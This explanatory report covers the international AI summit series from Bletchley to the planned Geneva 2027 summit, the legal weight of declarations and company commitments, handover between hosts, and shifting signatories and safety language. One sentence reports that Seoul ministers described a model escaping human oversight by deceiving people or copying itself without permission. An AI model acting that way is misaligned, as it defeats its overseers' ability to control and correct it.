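# International AI summits, their follow-on meetings in Kigali and Geneva, and what their commitments have produced

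## The AI summits and the kinds of promise they make

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Governments endorsed a joint text at each of the first four summits, and companies made their own promises at Seoul and New Delhi. None of these texts is a treaty. As delegates arrived in New Delhi for the fourth summit, the London policy institute Chatham House described international efforts to govern AI so far as "limited, non-binding, principles-based" and a global treaty as "a distant dream" (*Do AI summits work?*, 2026).

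### Frontier AI and risks that cross borders

The summits began with a fairly narrow subject, the most advanced AI systems. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities ...". It also includes some narrow, specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm. Six months later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Their definition, archived by AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers only general-purpose models and systems. The governments' definition could therefore include a program that only designs proteins, while the companies' would not.

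Neither definition contains a fixed measure of size or skill, so the models they cover change as the technology advances. A model that was at the frontier in November 2023 no longer is, and a promise about frontier AI applies to new systems without being renegotiated. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the wording alone exactly which models count.

At Bletchley, governments declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, but they did not explain how the harm would cross borders. Ministers at Seoul were more concrete in the statement reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They described a model that gives meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human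 oversight by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. A border would stop neither, because people can use a model outside its developer's country, infections spread with travellers, and software can copy itself to any connected computer it manages to enter.

Many countries are also exposed to AI systems that they do not build. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Most other governments have few or no frontier developers under their jurisdiction. To influence how companies build and test frontier models, they have to work through other governments or deal directly with the companies. This does not apply to every AI risk. For example, a national regulator can usually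 deal with a biased hiring tool without outside help.

### Treaties, declarations, company commitments and funding pledges

A treaty binds the states that join it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests for a treaty: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the text, and the text is in writing. If a state fails to do what the treaty requires, the other parties can demand that it stop the breach and repair the damage. After a serious breach, they may suspend or end the treaty. An international court can rule on the dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, so even treaties often depend on inspection and diplomatic pressure for their enforcement.

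Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to bind themselves, according to the same United Nations guide. But a declaration can still be a treaty, as the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is. Its status depends on what the governments intended, which lawyers look for in the wording. The United States told the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, that it reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. The summit declarations avoid this vocabulary. At Bletchley, governments wrote that they "affirm", "resolve" and "look forward". In New Delhi, they mostly "take note of" initiatives, and the short text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

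A government that ignores such a declaration breaks no law. Rolf Einar Fife, who chairs the Commission's drafting committee, set out its working definition in June 2026 in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). Under that definition, an agreement of this kind "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law, and the committee uses the word "participants" instead of "parties". It added "as such" because these texts can matter indirectly, for example as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, written for US legislators, notes that non-binding instruments may also create significant moral and political incentives to comply. A government that ignores a declaration therefore faces criticism and some loss of trust if others notice.

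Governments accept such a weak remedy partly because it makes agreement quick. The United States counts flexibility and minimal procedure among the main benefits of non-binding texts, which a president can enter without approval from Congress. Rival powers can also endorse the same text. Fortune (2026) reported that both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, though it is doubtful that either would have accepted the same words as law.

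A company's voluntary commitment is a public promise, and firms cannot conclude treaties with states. The companies at Seoul did "undertake" to develop frontier models responsibly, a word diplomats usually keep for binding texts, but the commitments are called voluntary in the same sentence of the AGORA copy. The companies' clearest duty was to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how the company will measure and handle severe risks, before the Paris summit. Each company sets its own limits on acceptable risk in its framework, and it may change its approach later if it gives its reasons in public. Missing the publication date is an obvious breach. Whether anything else counts as a breach depends largely on what the company wrote, and the signatories named no body to rule on it. A company that falls short faces criticism from governments, customers, staff and the press, and legal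 consequences only if a legislature has meanwhile turned the promise into law.

A funding pledge is a promise of money by a government, a company or a development bank. One example is the $60 billion fund for AI in Africa announced at Kigali in April 2025. Pledges are easier to measure than most promises, but the announcement is only the first stage. For the United States, an obligation to pay the costs of a joint project requires a binding text, and a donor usually takes on that obligation by signing a separate contribution agreement. The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, publishes figures for each stage. Its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) shows that donors to its second replenishment had announced about $10.5 billion, confirmed $10.0 billion in signed agreements and paid in $5.5 billion by 31 July 2026. Donors pay on a schedule, so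 the unpaid part is not necessarily late.

Pledges can also shrink. The United States promised the Green Climate Fund $3 billion in its first funding round, and President Trump later refused to deliver two-thirds of that, as the World Economic Forum (2019) reported. The fund now lists the American pledge for that round as $2 billion, fully paid. Its table omits the remaining $1 billion, so a reader who saw only the current figures would conclude that the United States had paid everything it promised.

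### The three strands

The summit series is the loosest of the three strands. It has no founding treaty, and each host picks the name and the theme. Britain called its event a "safety" summit, France an "action" summit and India an "impact" summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the next theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

The second strand consists of the follow-on meetings. In paragraph 6 of their February 2025 statement, reproduced by Digital Watch as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Paris participants looked forward to "next AI milestones" as occasions "to follow up on our commitments and continue to take concrete actions". Their examples were the Kigali summit, the third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI hosted by Thailand and UNESCO (the UN's education, science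 and culture agency), the 2025 World AI Conference and the 2025 AI for Good Global Summit. The paragraph assigns no particular commitment to any of these meetings and includes no request to report back. The same wording appears in a draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened.

The summit series created none of these meetings. AI for Good dates from 2017 and the World AI Conference from 2018, and the draft of 7 February shows that Kigali was already on the calendar before leaders reached Paris. The meetings also have separate organisers. Rwanda hosted the Kigali meeting. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, runs AI for Good with other UN agencies and the Swiss government, and several Chinese ministries organise the World AI Conference with the city of Shanghai, according to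 Tanner and colleagues. Rwanda, Thailand, China and Switzerland all appear among the signatories on the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), so their governments had endorsed using their own events to follow up the Paris commitments. But each organiser kept its own agenda and guest list, and paragraph 6 gave none of them a budget or a mandate for the extra work.

The third strand is the United Nations process. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation in which states committed to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 UN member states may take part in the Dialogue, whereas a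 summit host decides whom to invite. Unlike a summit, the Dialogue does not depend on a volunteer host for its next session, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised pointed out that its present mandate covers only one more meeting.

These strands overlap at several points. The Paris participants reaffirmed their support for the two UN bodies, and digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* reports that a Swiss minister announced the dates of the 2027 summit at AI for Good in July 2026. Dates can differ slightly between accounts. The Indian government's Digital India site gives 18–19 February 2026 for the New Delhi summit, while the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 16 to 21 February for the wider event.

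| Date | Host | Official title | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration, Statement of Intent and Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair, Paris | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet |
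| April 2025 | Rwanda, Kigali | Global AI Summit on Africa | Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence |
| June 2025 | Thailand and UNESCO, Bangkok | 3rd Global Forum on the Ethics of AI | Discussion of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| July 2025 | ITU, Geneva | AI for Good Global Summit 2025 | Talks and workshops on AI uses and technical standards |
| July 2025 | China, Shanghai | 2025 World AI Conference | Chinese proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization |
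| 18–19 February 2026 | India, New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments by companies |
| 6–7 July 2026 | United Nations, Geneva | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first session | Presentation of the Scientific Panel's first report |
| 7–10 July 2026 | ITU, Geneva | AI for Good Global Summit 2026 | First meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission |
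| 17–20 July 2026 | China, Shanghai | 2026 World AI Conference | Agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| May 2027 (planned) | United Nations, New York | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, second session | To come |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland, Geneva | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | To come |

### Four questions to ask of a promise

No court will enforce the summit declarations or the companies' commitments, so their value depends on what governments and companies did afterwards. To judge that value, it helps to ask whether each promise was specific, whether anyone checked it, whether it was kept, and whether the same thing would have happened without it.

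A promise is specific if an outsider could tell, on a known date, whether the promiser had kept it. The companies' promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit is specific. A government's decision to "take note of" a charter is not, because the government can keep its word by doing nothing more. Checking a promise requires a person or body other than the promiser, with access to the evidence and somewhere to publish the result. The Green Climate Fund's table is a simple example, though the missing American billion shows that a checker must also keep the original promise on file. Whether a promise was kept is a separate question from whether anyone checked it, since companies and governments sometimes keep promises that nobody monitors.

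The last question is the hardest to answer, as the safety frameworks show. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, dates the first such policies to September 2023, eight months before Seoul, which suggests that some companies would have published theirs without the Seoul commitments. But the British government told the UK Parliament that it had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies in the run-up to Bletchley, so the prospect of that first summit may have prompted some of the early ones. Companies that first published after signing at Seoul are a better test of the commitments' effect, although new laws and pressure from customers could also have influenced them.

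## How one summit passes work to the next

The summit series has no treaty or permanent office, so each host government has to take over the work left by the previous one. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, calls this arrangement ad hoc in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. It argues that without a secretariat or coordinating body, there is no predictable continuity between hosts.

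### From volunteering to handover

A summit starts when a government offers to hold one. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti told journalists that Geneva could host in 2026, although his government had not yet discussed the idea (Swissinfo, *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). India took 2026, and in June 2025 the Swiss cabinet announced that it intended to host in 2027 instead (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). The cabinet confirmed the plan the following January but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). President Guy Parmelin announced at that summit that Switzerland was ready, and Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028. The two Swiss press releases mention no rival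 candidate and no vote.

The host then chooses the subject, and each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University. France, for example, organised its summit around public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Anne Bouverot, who headed the event, also wanted to use it to launch three ideas that France's national AI commission had recommended: a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards.

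The host also decides whom to invite. Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to the first day at Bletchley, and all of them endorsed the declaration. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed a separate statement on safety testing. South Korea and Britain brought back both groups for Seoul, with the leaders meeting by video. France then invited about 90 countries, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published before the summit by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Many of the governments in Paris had therefore played no part in the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul.

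Officials from the host country prepare the joint text and negotiate it with other delegations, often through "sherpas", the personal representatives of heads of government. The host does not decide the content alone. By the first morning in Paris, delegates were discussing a leaked copy of the statement, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. It cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

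The summits have no fixed handover procedure, and Velasco and colleagues list standard procedures among the things the series still had to create. Instead, hosts have worked together. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, India co-chaired Paris, and Swiss officials collaborated with India before New Delhi. Individuals therefore hold much of the institutional memory. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on Bletchley and was then its co-lead negotiator for Seoul, but he left his post as the prime minister's AI adviser in July 2024, seven months before Paris.

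### Three ways to carry work forward

At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific report on the safety of frontier AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and his team published an interim version at Seoul and the full version for Paris. The work had its own chair, writers and delivery dates, so it continued between summits even though France had quite different priorities from Britain.

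At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, almost nine months later. A deadline like this needs no institution as long as everybody expects the next meeting, and Velasco and colleagues credit the regular schedule of the early summits with turning discussions into firm commitments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a tracker that rated six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant, and six as falling short. Civil society groups tracked compliance because the signatories at Seoul had not assigned anyone to do it.

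The Paris summit used the weakest method, a mention in its statement. The signatories named Kigali and AI for Good as places for follow-up but asked neither for a report, and it is not clear whether either sent them one. No permanent office existed to receive such a report and pass it on to India.

### Where the chain broke

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet argue in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that Paris dropped much of what the first two summits had started. They claim that France sidelined the scientists behind the safety report, and that the official programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that had promised frameworks at Seoul.

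The second claim is plausible but hard to confirm. Before the summit, GovAI described safety work as a core component of the Paris programme, within the "Trust" track. France therefore kept safety on the agenda, but participants could have discussed it at length without checking whether each company had published what it promised. Campos and Touzet cite no list of sessions, and they acknowledge that side events showed progress in research on managing AI risks. The Seoul commitments set a date for publication but did not require France to discuss the results.

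Governments were also slow to carry out their agreement at Seoul to define thresholds for AI risk and decide how to respond when a system reached one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* still listed this work as a next step in July 2025, five months after the Paris summit.

The intervals between summits have grown. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. De Zoete objected to the trend soon after Paris, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. "We can't wait 12 months," he wrote, because companies had begun to release new models every quarter. He wanted a summit every six months. At the quarterly pace he described, developers will release about five rounds of models between New Delhi and Geneva.

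### The Oxford Martin proposals

The January 2025 memo proposed ways to fix these weaknesses without building a large bureaucracy. Its thirty authors include de Zoete, Bengio, Chinese scholars and two Google DeepMind employees, and not all of them agreed with every recommendation. The initiative also held a workshop with organisers of the previous summits.

They proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of frontier AI, which they called "advanced AI", and would bring together a core group of governments, with the leading companies as possible observers. They suggested choosing members by their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over frontier developers, concentration of expert talent and regulation. They named fifteen countries and the European Union as likely members, including the United States, China, Britain, India, Singapore and the United Arab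 Emirates. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. They advised governments that wanted to sign a political declaration to concentrate on Track 1.

Earlier summits also divided participants into a large group and a small one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a larger track that included China and a smaller one for American allies, whereas the Oxford plan would put China in the inner group.

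Hosting would rotate between regions, and Track 1 countries within the chosen region could bid for the summit. The core group would choose the host two years in advance, giving it time to prepare and letting companies and governments know their next deadline. Switzerland, the 2027 host, is not among the suggested Track 1 members, so a strict reading of the rule would have excluded it, even though the proposal also favours neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend.

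The previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a "troika", a practice borrowed from the G20. The memo also cites the European Union, where three successive presidencies agree on a shared eighteen-month programme. A steering committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda for frontier AI, while each host would set the agenda for Track 2. Hosts would keep the final say over what their own summit produced, so a government with other priorities could still drop an inherited task, though the previous and next hosts would see it do so.

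For day-to-day work, the authors wanted a small secretariat with a core team that stays through several summits and extra staff from each host. They also considered a lighter arrangement like the G7's, in which the host does most of the work and records tend to be patchy, and a fully independent office. An independent office would preserve knowledge between summits best, but governments would have to negotiate its funding, and its location could cause distrust. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that provides the secretariat for the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental initiative.

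The last main proposal was for ministers and technical experts from the core group to meet between annual summits to review progress on earlier promises and discuss the latest scientific findings. At such a meeting, they could have examined the companies' safety frameworks regardless of what France put on its main programme.

The memo called for governments to name the next three hosts and begin setting up the secretariat within six months, then agree rules on participation and handover within a year. Eighteen months later, an update titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reported that governments had announced hosts through 2028, but the series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The update renewed the call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical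 meetings, which suggests that governments had adopted none of these in full.

Even hosting has changed only in part. The Emirates announced its plans about two years ahead, as the memo had recommended, but Switzerland received its final confirmation only sixteen months before its summit. Both countries volunteered, and there is no sign of the regional bidding envisioned in the memo. Switzerland has worked with India and, according to Parmelin, looks forward to working with the Emirates. In practice this resembles a troika, though it depends on the goodwill of the three governments.

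### The case for keeping the series informal

The Oxford memo itself gives good reasons for caution about permanent structures. The loose format helped attract governments because joining committed them to very little. A host that can shape the event around its own interests has a reason to involve its head of government, and a leader's attention gives negotiators more leverage over companies and other states. Fixed rules could weaken that incentive, deter countries that dislike outside constraints, and make it harder to respond when the technology changes. For these reasons, the memo treats sustained political will as more important than any particular design.

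The evidence for an informal format is thin, however, because it comes mostly from two summits. The paper acknowledges that determined leaders in Britain and France may have done as much as the format to secure high-level engagement, and that later hosts may lack the early hosts' expertise in AI safety. An experienced government can manage without a permanent team more easily than a small government that has to learn the subject, find the records and organise the event at the same time.

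These arguments apply more strongly to a committee that controls the agenda, which takes power away from the host, than to a public list of past promises and the current status of each. The list would take almost no power from the host and would cost little to maintain.

### Whether to deal only with frontier AI

The summits' agenda widened over the first three meetings. Bletchley dealt with the safety of frontier AI, Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris added work, culture and many kinds of AI far from the frontier. In *The AI Summit Series*, written before the Paris summit, Velasco accepts that the wider agenda brought attention to neglected issues and let people discuss how they are connected, but she argues that the series needs a clear niche. Leaders already attend the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and AI for Good, and they will not keep coming to a summit that repeats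 the same conversations. A long agenda also divides their attention and leads to promises on too many unrelated topics for anyone to follow. She recommends focusing mainly on frontier AI, working closely with the AI safety institutes, and setting up joint working groups that continue from one summit to the next.

Shortly before the fourth summit, the news outlet Transformer made a similar complaint in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, saying that the summit's lack of focus made concrete results unlikely.

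Others thought the wider agenda was overdue. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) presents New Delhi as a direct challenge to the "narrow agendas" of earlier summits. The African policy institute welcomed the attention to using AI for development and to reduce digital divides, but acknowledged that experts doubted whether the summit could change the course of international governance. The argument for a wider agenda has practical force because most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and can do little at a meeting devoted entirely to such companies except endorse a text.

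The two-track plan is meant to satisfy both sides, but it shifts their disagreement to who decides. Countries in Track 2 could discuss how to use AI while a group of sixteen negotiated over risks that might affect them all. The Global Network Initiative has asked for nearly the opposite, "mingled tracks" where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. Velasco and colleagues accept that dividing the subject could be artificial, and they also want the summits to address the needs of poorer countries. They still prefer a small core group because they expect it to reach decisions faster.

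The early record partly supports Velasco. The scientific report and the companies' safety frameworks, which carried work from one summit to another, both came from meetings that prioritized frontier AI. But those meetings also had fewer guests and hosts with unusual expertise, so the narrow subject may not fully explain the results.

### Keeping track of the promises

Because there is no official record, outside organisations have started to keep their own. In *Reflections and Recommendations*, the Global Network Initiative urged organisers to evaluate progress on past commitments as well as set new priorities, and to make clear how they will choose hosts and coordinate agendas. The week after New Delhi, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, civil society groups and researchers, promised in *Building Momentum* to track progress on past and future summit commitments and to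 state exactly how far participants had carried out what they agreed at each summit. It also planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and named the 2026 AI for Good summit and the UN Global Dialogue as occasions to discuss past achievements. The Paris signatories had mentioned this kind of follow-up but had not organised it.

In July 2026 Partnership on AI launched the Global AI Progress Hub, which it describes in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) as a public tracker where organisations can share the actions they are taking. The hub is useful, but it differs from the exercise promised in February. A company or ministry that reports its own progress can leave out any promise it has abandoned. According to Partnership on AI, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said at the launch that the field lacks "proof", meaning a verified, shared baseline of good practice.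 To provide that for the summits, the coalition would need to start with the original texts and check each promise against evidence that did not come only from whoever made it.

### Preparing for Geneva

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition and conference centre. In August 2026, the Swiss Federal Council chose two priorities for it: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). This agenda is closer to the broad ones of Paris and New Delhi than to Bletchley's, though it explicitly mentions safety.

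On the same day, the cabinet appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to help shape the summit's strategy, bring in senior figures from Switzerland and abroad, and encourage initiatives that might result from the summit. She has overall responsibility for coordinating the preparations, while Rösti's department leads the work inside the federal administration. Gianotti has experience running an institution that many governments fund and share, but her appointment covers only this summit.

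The government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. In June 2025 it had expected to cover the cost from existing budgets, with help from sponsors and other outside contributors. It now promises that financial contributions will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Switzerland also has commercial interests of its own. At a preparatory event in Bern in September 2026, Rösti said the main aim was to show that the country offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Two months earlier, at the UN Global Dialogue, he had instead told delegates that Switzerland wanted developing countries to take part in AI and rule-making to be more closely connected with science and practical use, according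 to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

The Bern event was part of "Road to Geneva", a series of meetings and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* describes one of the first, an invitation-only roundtable on Switzerland's strategy that two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate in Zurich on 1 April 2026. The timing of other meetings could also help connect the different strands of AI diplomacy. The UN Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, as Tanner and colleagues noted. AI for Good will run alongside the Geneva summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's events listing.

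Neither the August announcement nor the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' page on the summit includes a plan to review the outcomes of earlier promises. The office describes the framework as open enough to allow for new developments, so the organisers could still add one.

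## Which governments sign, and how the texts change

Endorsements rose from 28 countries and the European Union for the first declaration, at Bletchley Park, to about 92 for the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Over the same period, references to AI safety fell from 15 at Bletchley to 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the research centre Carnegie India. The official texts confirm the overall trend, but some of these figures need correcting, and the decline in safety references began later than the counts suggest.

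### Counting the signatures

The UK government lists 28 countries and the EU as the original supporters of the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

Seoul is harder to compare because it produced two texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry. The ministers' list is almost the same as Bletchley's, without Brazil, China and Ireland but with Mexico and New Zealand added. It includes India, which the Carnegie table marks as a notable omission at Seoul. Singh and colleagues compare only the leaders' declaration, so in their figures support seems to collapse after Bletchley and then recover. They also give the declaration's total as nine countries, although they name ten.

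Published counts of the Paris signatories range from 57 to 60. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* seems to have counted all 60 as countries. Six Bletchley signatories are missing from the list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The RUSI commentary on Paris describes several Bletchley signatories as having refused to sign, though some governments may be missing because they had not decided in time.

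The number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration kept changing because governments continued to join. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, gave 86 countries. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, gives 88 countries and international organisations. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from the Indian reference site Vikaspedia, gives 91 countries and organisations.

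The Carnegie table lists 92 countries plus the EU and the UN fund. Its country count is probably two too high, because Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that the United States joined 91 other "countries and international organizations", for a total of 92. About 90 countries is therefore the safest figure.

Based on the embassy's list, only eighteen countries and the EU endorsed a text at every summit. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are not among them. China signed neither Seoul text and the United States refused to sign in Paris, so the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones both countries signed.

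### From "safety" to "secure and trusted"

Carnegie's safety figures make sense only if they count both "safe" and "safety". By that count, the official texts contain 15 mentions for Bletchley, 6 for Paris and none for New Delhi, all matching Carnegie's figures. The Seoul leaders' declaration contains 12, while Carnegie reports 14. Counts of the exact phrase "AI safety" and the word "frontier" change differently across the summits.

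| Text | Endorsed by | "Safe" or "safety" | "AI safety" | "Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, later also New Zealand | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 25 | 9 | 12 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | 2 | 0 |
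| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | About 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Counts exclude titles and headings.)

Ministers at Seoul wrote more about safety and frontier AI than governments have at any other summit, partly because their statement is the longest of the five texts. Coverage of these topics fell sharply between Seoul and the Paris summit nine months later.

Counting words is a crude method. One of the ministers' 25 mentions is about "social safety nets", and a government could write about dangerous models without using the word "safety". The governments in New Delhi did not write about them in other words either, and "risk", "governance" and "human rights" are also missing from the declaration. At Bletchley, governments called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI and find ways to address them. In New Delhi they wrote more mildly that "deepening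 our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and did not mention acting on what they learn.

Governments also changed their minds about who should act. At Bletchley they said the developers of frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. At Seoul, ministers recognised their own role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks, and planned to work out the thresholds at which those risks would become severe. The New Delhi text mentions "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation".

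Some of this is a change of label. One of India's seven working groups for the summit was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository of tools for testing AI systems. The declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", which sounds similar. Singh and colleagues point out that India kept some safety work going without pressing other governments to accept the word "safety".

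### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions" about national security. Five months later, in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same two reasons for not signing. She added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

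Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. The prime minister's office denied that the government was following the US lead.

The Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no reasons for refusing, and suggested that the two countries had opposite motives. Vice President JD Vance's speech, transcribed in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), explains the general US attitude. He told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI, so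 he objected to the kind of rules Europe was writing rather than to all international rules.

Washington reportedly wanted the statement to leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. The final text omits only existential risk. The signatories cited General Assembly resolutions, promised to support the UN's plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. They also mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity, and RUSI notes wide speculation that such language put off the Trump administration.

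### Why they signed in New Delhi

A year later, it was unclear until the end whether the United States would sign. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit on 20 February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also criticised "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and advised other countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration. India delayed the declaration for a day to collect more signatures, and the United States was among the signatories when it was published on 21 February.

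The text had become much easier for Washington to accept. It contains nothing about existential risk, the United Nations, gender or diversity, and it covers the environment mainly through energy efficiency. Governments promised to respect "national sovereignty" and described nearly every initiative as voluntary. Brookings infers that the administration may be open to this kind of cooperation while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies.

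The declaration encouraged countries to adopt AI widely, which also suited American plans to sell the technology abroad. In the same speech, Kratsios promoted American chips, cloud services and models as a route to "AI sovereignty", and announced new programmes to help developing countries pay for them. That day, the United States also signed a separate declaration with India, in which the two governments promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

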